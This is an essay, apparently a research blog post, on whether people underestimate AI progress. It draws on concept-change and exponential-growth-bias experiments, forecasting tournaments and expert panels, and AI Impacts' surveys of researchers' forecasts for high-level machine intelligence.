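People's standards can shift even when change is abrupt, according to experiments on how people apply categories. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue. At first half the dots came from the blue half of the range, and for some students this share later fell to 6%. Those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. When clear cases of threatening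 faces or unethical research proposals became rare, people widened those categories too.

The shift persisted in students who knew that blue dots would become rarer. It also persisted when the experimenters told people to be consistent and offered $10 to each of the five most consistent participants.

Impressive AI results have become more common, so the relevant experiment is the one that raised the share of blue dots, from 6% to 50%. The 22 students in the analysis became less likely to call borderline dots blue. By analogy, someone who rarely saw a computer do anything clever might be impressed when one wrote a passable sonnet, but no longer be impressed once every chatbot could do it. That would produce the AI effect without the wounded pride that Tesler and Hofstadter described.

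The original experiment's result may apply to AI's mistakes, which have become rarer on many tasks. Users could start rejecting answers they would once have accepted, such as a correct report in the wrong tone. If their idea of a failure widened in this way, a steadily improving model could seem no better than before.

In another version of the experiment, an immediate drop from 50% to 6% blue dots had about the same effect as a gradual decline. So people's standards can shift even when change is sudden, and the visibility of AI launches may not prevent this. But the experiment divided only 37 students among three groups, so it could have missed a modest difference.

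These results are weaker evidence of underestimation than they may appear. Levari and colleagues point out that questions such as "Is this dot blue?" have no objectively correct answer. A student who stopped calling a dot blue had changed how they used the word, but might still have been able to pick its exact shade from a chart. Likewise, someone can stop calling a system "AGI" without changing their mind about what it can do.

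The effect can also go in the opposite direction. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that in many studies of visual search, where people look for a target such as a particular object in a cluttered picture, observers missed more targets when targets were rare. They became more reluctant to count an ambiguous item as a target. If judgements of AI worked like that, people would become more willing to call a borderline result impressive as impressive results became common. The dot experiments alone cannot show which of these situations using AI resembles.

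### Underestimating growth that compounds

The evidence for exponential growth bias is much more consistent. In a 1975 experiment, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a series that grew by a factor of e, about 2.72, every year, and asked them to predict its value in the tenth year. Continuing the series gives e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Nine in ten participants guessed less than half of that.

According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, people continued a series as if its growth exponent were typically less than a fifth of its true size. In *Perception of inflation*, Jones (1984) argued that a polynomial, a formula built from powers such as x and x², better described the errors in another study. The two accounts differ on how people extend a series, but both formulas grow too slowly.

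Giving people more of the series didn't improve their extrapolation, as the title of the first of these papers reports, so longer experience may not correct the error. Savings accounts are among the most familiar examples of compounding, yet *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* found that most participants expected 40 years of savings to grow in a straight line. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) tested 521 people on linear and exponential trends. Participants extended straight lines precisely and with little bias but consistently underestimated noisy exponential growth, so the error isn't just general caution about the future.

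Exponential growth bias can also distort what people believe about the present. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports a March 2020 study in which participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. On average, their estimates rose in nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over the whole period by 45.7%. If people reconstruct the history of AI in the same way, they will overestimate what older models could do and underestimate both what today's models can do and how fast AI has improved. The epidemic had been growing for too short a time for anyone to have become used to it, so familiarity does not explain the participants' error.

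The size of the error depends on how the growth is described. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, one group was told a disease's daily growth rate and another was told its doubling time. Each question received 102 to 116 answers.

| Question | Correct answer, about | Median when told the growth rate | Median when told the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow spread (9% a day, or doubling in 8 days) | 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
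| Fast spread (26% a day, or doubling in 3 days) | 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Effect of slowing the fast spread to the slow one | 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

Doubling times made people more accurate throughout. For the slow spread, they reduced the share of biased answers from 65% to 41%, and the median answer was even slightly too high. This evidence supports METR's choice to report AI progress as a doubling time. But even with doubling times, 67% of answers about the fast spread were biased, as were 87% of answers about the effect of changing the rate.

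The last row matters for AI because the doubling time of AI time horizons has changed. If time horizons double every seven months, they grow about 11-fold in two years. If they double every four months, they grow 64-fold. A reader who sees "seven months" replaced by "four months" might reasonably think the change is modest.

A graph's scale can make people's forecasts of growth better or worse. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* tested 122 people on 20 figures each. They underestimated an epidemic's growth most when it was well advanced and shown on an ordinary scale. Their predictions were more accurate on logarithmic scales, where every doubling takes up the same height. But *Is my visualization better than yours?* found that people who saw a logarithmic scale overestimated the growth, and that they misread the small marks between its main values. A chart of AI progress could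 therefore lead readers to forecast too little growth or too much.

Another remedy is to present growth as a decreasing series. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people made considerably smaller errors with decreasing series, and that about a quarter of participants answered correctly when they saw the series as numbers. For AI, we could ask how many pieces a 40-hour project must be cut into for each to fit within a model's time horizon. As the horizon doubles from one hour to two, four and eight, the answer falls from 40 to 20, 10 and 5. Those numbers make it hard to think that a whole project is still decades away, though the model might still fail at many of the pieces or at putting them together.

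### From two hours to sixteen

Suppose an AI system could handle one-hour tasks four months ago and can handle two-hour tasks now. One person expects the task length to grow by another hour every four months, while another expects it to keep doubling.

| | Four months ago | Now | In 4 months | In 8 months | In 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours | 4 hours | 5 hours |
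| Continued doubling | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
| Doubling, compared with four months earlier | | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| Doubling, compared with the first system | | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |

If the doubling continues, the straight-line forecast of 5 hours is less than a third of the true figure. This mistake doesn't require habituation, because someone who had never used AI could make it after reading the two starting figures. They might do even worse if they followed the rule from 1975. Applying a fifth of the true exponent to the coming year gives 2 × 8^0.2, or about 3 hours.

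A long-time user whose baseline resets with every model forgets the one-hour system and compares each new model only with the last, so they see a doubling every time. If they expect the next model to double as well, their forecast will be correct. But they wouldn't realise that the system had improved 16-fold since they started, as the bottom row shows. A shifting baseline hides accumulated change, while exponential growth bias distorts the forecast, and a person can easily have either without the other.

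Habituation and misjudging growth should also feel different. Someone who redraws a straight-line forecast every four months expects 3 hours and gets 4, then expects 6 and gets 8, then expects 12 and gets 16. Each result is a third better than they expected, so progress keeps surprising them. With habituation, surprise should fade. A person who complains that every new model is boring may be habituated, but one who keeps having to raise their forecasts, like the METR researcher who had underestimated AI "again", has more likely misjudged the growth.

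### When the straight line is the better forecast

Many of these experiments count people as wrong if they don't continue the curve. That is fair when the experimenter has told them the growth rate, but less fair with a real technology, where nobody knows how long the growth will last. The figures of one hour and two hours fit a straight line as well as a doubling, and a person who answers "5 hours" may understand compounding but doubt that it will continue. To tell doubt from bias, a researcher would have to ask what the person expects *if* the doubling continues.

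The doubter may be right. Suppose progress slows from one doubling every four months to one every six, starting today.

| Time from now | Straight line | Actual, doubling every six months | Forecast, doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
| 2 years | 8 hours | 32 hours | 128 hours |
| 3 years | 11 hours | 128 hours | 1,024 hours |

After one year, the cautious straight-line forecast is too low by a factor of 1.6, while the exponential forecast is too high by a factor of 2. After two years, both are wrong by a factor of four. By the third year, the straight-line forecast has fallen further behind, even though progress did slow down. If growth had stopped after one more doubling, at 4 hours, the straight-line forecast for the first year would be nearly perfect and the exponential forecast would be four times too high.

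Cautious forecasts therefore work best over short periods or when growth is about to end, and lead to large errors if compounding continues, even at a reduced rate. METR's reported doubling time has so far shortened, so even a person who compounded correctly at the older rate would have forecast too little progress.

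## Whether forecasts of AI capability were too low

Forecasts with a number and a date give more direct evidence than experiments with coloured dots or epidemics, because anyone can check them against what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts made just before ChatGPT came out, when very few of the forecasters could have got used to a capable chatbot.

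### The tournament before ChatGPT

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The rest were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then superforecasters debated the questions with other superforecasters and experts with other experts. Each group of superforecasters then merged with a group of experts for another debate, and everyone forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* adds that FRI designed the process to encourage reasoning that made other people's forecasts more accurate,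 and that participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, which was a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Three of the questions were about how well AI would score on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts). A fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual results.

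| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold level by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Better general-purpose models probably drove all four results, so together they were closer to one large surprise than four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 500 by the experts' figures and 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. Because they were probably linked, the chance could have been as high as the lowest figure in each column, which is 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. Even so, both groups clearly expected too little progress, especially the superforecasters.

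Public familiarity with chatbots can't have caused these errors, because there was hardly any in October 2022. The experts had presumably seen more of the earlier language models than the superforecasters had, yet they gave higher probabilities, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if familiarity lowers estimates.

The experts may just have expected more of technology in general, though. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts' forecasts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. The groups' low expectations of AI therefore need a more specific explanation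 than pessimism about new technology.

Across all 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, or even a rule that assumed no change. Many of those questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly, so the comparison doesn't show that either rule would have predicted AI well.

### Forecasters who had been warned

Forecasts were too low partly because some forecasters had old information. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI benchmarks from Hypermind, a forecasting platform. Its forecasters predicted a score of 12.7% on the MATH benchmark by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, because a single model, Google's Minerva, had raised the record from about 7%.

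Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the tournament's superforecasters also missed Minerva in their first round. They gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024, although Minerva had just reached 50%. Steinhardt suggests that they may have run out of time. They raised their forecasts after the group discussions, and one participant cited the Hypermind result as a warning "to not underestimate future progress", but the final forecasts were still too low.

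In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he was slightly too high on MATH and somewhat too low on MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but badly on MMLU, where the true score was far outside the range they considered likely. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would give 74.2%, so in effect they forecast less than AI researchers already knew how to do.

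*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, takes this as evidence that machine-learning researchers became better calibrated by the second year while superforecasters kept underestimating. This probably overstates how much the researchers improved, because Steinhardt's view of their first-year performance came from informal hallway conversations, whereas in the second year they wrote down numbers and could earn a small reward for accuracy. He thinks some of the improvement came from this extra effort, and some from experts who volunteer forecasts being more likely to be right.

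### The expert panel

FRI now asks people about AI every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years. According to FRI, the panel started with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. FRI also puts the questions to 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, and weights the public's answers to match the US population.

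In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

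That conclusion relies on only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the post. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and the experts' forecast for 2026 corresponds to about two. With so few problems, a model that scores 33% could easily have a true success rate of 20% or 50%. The top four models before GPT-5.2 had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. By the reader's count, GPT-5.2 added two problems to those AI could already solve.

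The scoring rule also favours high results. The benchmark's problems change over time, and FRI counts the best score on any set, so a lucky score still counts even if models do badly on the next set. Forecasters should have allowed for this, but someone who overlooked it could have forecast too low despite judging accurately how well AI writes code.

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon are better evidence. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, FRI asked how long the horizon would be by the end of the year if models had to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude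 Mythos Preview. The public's median forecast for the end of the year was already too low, and the experts' was only 0.3 hours above METR's figure.

Growth from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months, which is METR's long-run average. With a four-month doubling time, the forecast would have been about 6.4 hours. The median expert's forecast is therefore what we'd expect from someone who compounded correctly but used the older rate, though individual panellists may have reasoned differently.

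FRI also asked when a model would manage eight-hour tasks at the same 80% success rate. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. By November 2026, according to Faisal's second-hand figures, the best models had a 50% horizon of about a working week. With β set to 1, the formula given earlier puts the 80% horizon at a quarter of that, or about ten hours. This is only a rough sign that models were already close to eight hours, because a lower β would give a shorter horizon and METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

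LEAP's respondents also seem to have underestimated how soon AI would match the best human forecasters. ForecastBench compares AI systems' predictions with those that superforecasters made in 2024. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. By that summer, FRI had published a post titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. An earlier FRI post, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, had extended a straight line through past results and put parity about a year away, which proved more accurate than the panel's forecasts.

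Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) disputes how much such a result would mean. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections come from the panel's own comments. Many of the questions are about weather, sport and financial data, where quick access to data gives a machine an advantage. People also submit many AI systems, and with enough attempts one will beat the human score by luck. A superforecaster could have named an early date for these reasons while thinking that AI was still poor at judgement.

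### The public expects less than the experts

In its first three surveys, FRI compared public and expert forecasts on questions where a higher or lower answer clearly means more or less AI progress. The public's median forecast was below the experts' in 71% of cases, above it in 21%, and statistically indistinguishable from it in 9%. The median expert thought AI would assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, while the public's median was 10%. The median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, and the public's median was 12%.

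This doesn't show that the public is wrong, because most of the questions are about 2030 or 2040, and many are about the use of AI rather than its capability. If AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the public's forecasts for ride-hailing and work hours may be the more accurate ones. But early results are available for METR's time horizon, and there the public's lower forecast has been less accurate so far.

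The gap fits the exposure view better than habituation. People who work on AI or study it professionally see more of it than the average American, and they expect more progress. But the pattern doesn't continue within the panel. FRI compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs and found significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%, against about 5% expected by chance). On the exposure view, the industry staff should have stood out, though only 20 of the 76 worked at the five leading AI companies, which weakens the test.

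### A percentage that wasn't a probability

Critics found a mistake in how FRI reported one of LEAP's best-known results. The panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress through 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prizewinning novels and compresses years of research into days and weeks. FRI originally announced that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

The question had asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match. That percentage can be very different from the probability of a scenario. A panellist who is certain that 30% of colleagues will choose "rapid" and 70% something slower should answer 30%, despite seeing no chance that most of the panel will call progress rapid. FRI revised its wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. A comment below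 FRI's *Introducing LEAP* credits the blogger titotal with a full analysis of the error and thanks FRI for the revision.

Critics also objected to the slow scenario, the option with the least progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Anyone who expects much less progress still has to pick "slow", and the scale may suggest to all respondents that this much progress is the minimum. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" covers anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. If so, respondents disagreed about the current level of AI as well as its future, and the same answer could mean different things.

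Neither criticism affects the forecasts of benchmark scores or time horizons, which have ordinary numerical answers.

### Forecasts that were about right or too high

People who follow AI closely have sometimes predicted its benchmark scores very well. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a forecasting survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Its *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) reports usable answers from 421 people. Most had found the survey through X or the site's newsletter, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the best scores at the end of 2025.

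| Benchmark | Tasks | When the survey opened | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

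A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a reference solution by human experts. The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They had some help, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. That model raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% and the SWE-bench record to 71.7%. But on these five benchmarks, people immersed in AI showed no general tendency to underestimate it.

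The forecasters were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its assessment of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, but the total was $30.4 billion.

The revenue forecast was too low because forecasters started from too low a figure and expected too little growth, and each mistake accounts for about half of the gap. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was partly out of date. Epoch AI later estimated that revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, or 1.36 times as much. Forecasters also expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4, but it grew by a factor of about 4.8 from the corrected figure, which made the forecast too low by a further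 factor of 1.4.

These forecasters were right about the benchmarks but underestimated sales, which is odd because people often assume that benchmarks exaggerate AI's usefulness. Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI, reports that one participant's forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Revenue measures what customers will pay, though, and doesn't show that AI can do their jobs. The benchmark RE-Bench tests research skills directly, but its tasks are much tidier than real AI research.

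The most detailed forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes AI companies automating their programming and then building superintelligence, both in 2027. The AI Futures Project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimates that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario described. At that rate, the events of one year in the scenario would take about 18 months.

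The overall figure of 65% combines very different results. The scenario had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace in a central version of the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in a graph they had published, because the graph contained an error. Averaging all 15 predictions equally gives 75%. The authors prefer the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would dominate an equal average.

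AI 2027 was broadly right about products. In its scenario, assistants that could order food and handle a user's spreadsheets appeared in 2025 but struggled to win regular users, which is roughly what happened.

A scenario is one possible course of events, so missing its dates is less damaging than missing a median forecast. *AI 2027* nevertheless predicted faster progress than occurred, even though it came from some of the most attentive observers of AI. Some of the people who build AI have also overestimated its progress. In December 2024 Elon Musk called it "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. Judging by METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, that still hadn't happened in early 2026.

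### Why early results make forecasts look too low

People who check forecasts before their deadline will mostly find ones that were too slow, because a milestone can already have arrived early but can't yet be late. Suppose forecasters expect each of 100 milestones to arrive in 2030, and they are right on average, so that half arrive earlier and half later. By 2028, 20 might have arrived. All 20 came sooner than forecast, so the forecasters appear to have underestimated AI every time.

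The ForecastBench and Olympiad questions have this problem, because they asked when something would happen. The LiveCodeBench Pro and time horizon questions are a little different, because they asked what the record would be by a fixed date. A record can't go down, so once it passes a forecast, that forecast is certainly too low. But a forecast that is passed in the first month makes the news then, while one that turns out too high attracts no attention until the year is over.

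The tournament's questions about MATH and MMLU scores in 2024 and AI Digest's five benchmark questions avoid the problem, because their deadlines have passed and the results could have been higher or lower than forecast. The tournament's forecasts from 2022 were too low, and AI Digest's from the winter of 2024–25 were mixed.

How accurate forecasts look also depends on which questions are asked. Forecasters need a number that somebody will publish, so organisers tend to ask about benchmarks that AI companies report and work hard to improve on. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often puts SWE-bench first when it announces a model. There is no comparable tournament on how well AI chairs a difficult meeting. If Karpathy is right that AI has improved less at such tasks, forecasts about them might have been more accurate, or even too high.

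### Whether the errors shrank as people got used to AI

If habituation made people underestimate AI, their forecasts should have fallen further behind between 2021 and 2026. Comparing errors across benchmarks in percentage points can mislead, since a gain from 85% to 90% can be as hard to achieve as one from 30% to 40%. Using odds, the ratio of successes to failures, partly corrects for this because both gains multiply the odds by about 1.6.

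| Forecast made | Forecasters | Benchmark | Actual odds divided by forecast odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Hypermind | MATH | 7.0 |
| Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest respondents | Cybench | 2.8 |
| Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest respondents | OSWorld | 1.8 |
| Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest respondents | FrontierMath | 1.0 |
| Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest respondents | SWE-bench Verified | 0.6 |
| Late 2025 | LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | At least 3.0 |

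Numbers above 1 mean the forecast was too low. The largest error is the oldest, from before the public had chatbots like ChatGPT, and the results don't suggest that forecasts got steadily worse as AI became familiar. But the questions differ too much to show that forecasters improved. Hypermind's forecasters predicted almost a year ahead and missed a sudden jump, whereas GPT-5.2 overtook the LEAP experts' forecast almost immediately. AI Digest's respondents were enthusiasts who chose to take part, and LEAP's economists mostly weren't.

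A proper test would require asking the same people comparable questions every year, recording how much they use AI, and waiting for every forecast deadline to pass. LEAP could eventually do most of this, since it surveys the same panel repeatedly and will run until 2028.

A forecaster's public record is the nearest thing available to a repeated measurement. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, lowered their estimate of the chance of very fast automation because progress that year had not been unusually quick (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*). *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post on the same blog, reports that a few months later Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were well above the blog's earlier expectations, and that Opus 4.6 then exceeded the expectations its predecessor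 had raised. Dulled attention is a poor explanation for this, since the blog's writers had been following every release. The 2025 forecast was revised on the assumption that a few months of ordinary progress were evidence about the following years, and the next models came out before it could be revised again.

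## How forecasts of AGI and its economic effects have been revised

At the start of 2025, the Redwood Research writer who became more cautious after GPT-5 saw a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. After GPT-5, the writer lowered those figures to about 15% and 45%. One reason was that AI seemed unlikely to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, because time horizons would have to double every 96 days, twice as fast as the long-term trend. If the second-hand figure of 3.6 months is right, they were doubling about every 110 days by November 2026, close to the pace the writer had thought unlikely.

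Most forecasts put AGI after 2029, so nobody can score them yet, but people's revisions to them offer another test of the habituation view. If getting used to AI lowers people's estimates of its progress, the dates they give for AGI should move later as they see more AI, other things being equal.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

The longest series of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research project that since 2016 has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, defines HLMI as unaided machines accomplishing "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is stricter than most definitions of AGI because it covers every task and requires machines to cost less than human workers. AI Impacts also asks when all occupations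 will be fully automatable.

The table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance of reaching each milestone. The respondent numbers come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the HLMI dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Years away | All occupations automatable |
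|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 12 or 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the next fourteen months. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports a 13-year change, which implies a 2022 date of 2060, but AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) had given 2059. The two surveys asked mostly identical questions. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between them, in what AI Impacts called "an eventful fourteen months".

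Researchers' exposure to capable chatbots must have grown enormously between the summer of 2022 and December 2024, yet their forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 17 years closer. Habituation alone would have pushed those dates later.

All three revisions went in the same direction, as we'd expect if researchers had been slow to take in how fast AI was improving. If they had made full use of the evidence each time, nobody could have predicted which way the next survey would move. But three revisions are too few to prove much.

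AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026, 21 months after respondents answered. They answered before GPT-5 came out, so we can't tell from the date of 2042 what researchers thought when OpenAI announced the AGI era.

### Changes in who answered

Some of the shift could come from a change in the people surveyed. AI Impacts drew its respondents from two conferences in 2016 and 2022, but from six publication venues in 2023 and 2024. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three conferences in 2018 and found that the conference they attended had a statistically significant effect on every forecast. Those at a conference on human-level AI expected faster progress than the others, perhaps because people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to attend.

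The response rate also fell, from 21% in 2016 to 10% in 2024. AI Impacts sent the 2024 survey to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts' researchers think the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less at these venues. Employees of those companies see the strongest models first. If they also expect HLMI sooner, the survey has been losing the respondents with the earliest forecasts, and the real shift was larger than the table shows.

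Even with a fixed set of answers, the headline date depends on how analysts combine them. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2035. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 20% and 10%, the mean is 40% but the median is 20%, and the choice between them could move the group's date by years.

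Forecasts from different surveys can appear to show experts changing their minds when the surveys simply asked different questions. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. The corresponding date in AI Impacts' first survey was 2061, but this does not show that experts pushed their forecasts back by more than a decade as deep learning took off. Müller and Bostrom surveyed different people and used a lower bar, a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

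### Every task, but not every occupation

In the 2024 survey, researchers expected machines to be able to do every task by 2042 but didn't expect all occupations to be automatable until 2098. This 56-year gap is odd, because an occupation seems to consist of tasks. If machines could do each task better and more cheaply than people, it's hard to see what work would be left for people.

*High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* suggests several reasons for the gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations. Only the question about tasks tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so those who expect a disruption might give a later date for occupations. Respondents also consider particular occupations before the question about all of them, and someone who has just thought about a surgeon or a novelist may find full automation harder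 to imagine. People also may not see an occupation as just a collection of tasks.

The last few tasks could also make a large difference to forecast dates. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 2018 survey, the median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for, and would be able to do 60% in ten years. They saw a 50% chance of AI being able to do 90% of tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. By those answers, going from 90% to 99% would take 25 years, as long as going from 21.5% to 90%. A researcher who expects the last occupation to be automated late in the century may still expect AI to transform most work decades earlier.

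Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for every task moved two years earlier, while the date for all occupations moved 26 years later. The second change could be read as a sign of habituation but the first could not, although the two questions are supposed to be about nearly the same thing. After 2022 both dates moved earlier, the one for occupations by 66 years.

### Forecasters who changed direction

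Forecasters who publish regular updates are easier to follow than a survey that reaches different people each time, but few forecasters do this. FutureSearch notes that most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions, and that those who do generally don't update them.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, is an exception. Two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, give separate dates for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The table compares their revisions with those of the Metaculus crowd, which forecasts when a "weakly general" AI will exist, and with the AGI dates from FRI's expert panel, LEAP. All the forecasts are medians.

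| Source | Question | Date asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Around January 2026 | Late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Automated coder | Around January 2026 | Early 2032 |
| Lifland | Automated coder | April 2026 | Mid-2030 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | December 2025 | October 2027 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | July 2026 | August 2028 |
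| LEAP experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2047 |

Kokotajlo's dates come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Lifland's from AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). Both men pushed their AGI forecasts later during 2025, then brought them forward in early 2026. FutureSearch attributes the second revision to rapid progress at Anthropic. The forecasters' own reasons include their switch to a new version of METR's time horizon measurements.

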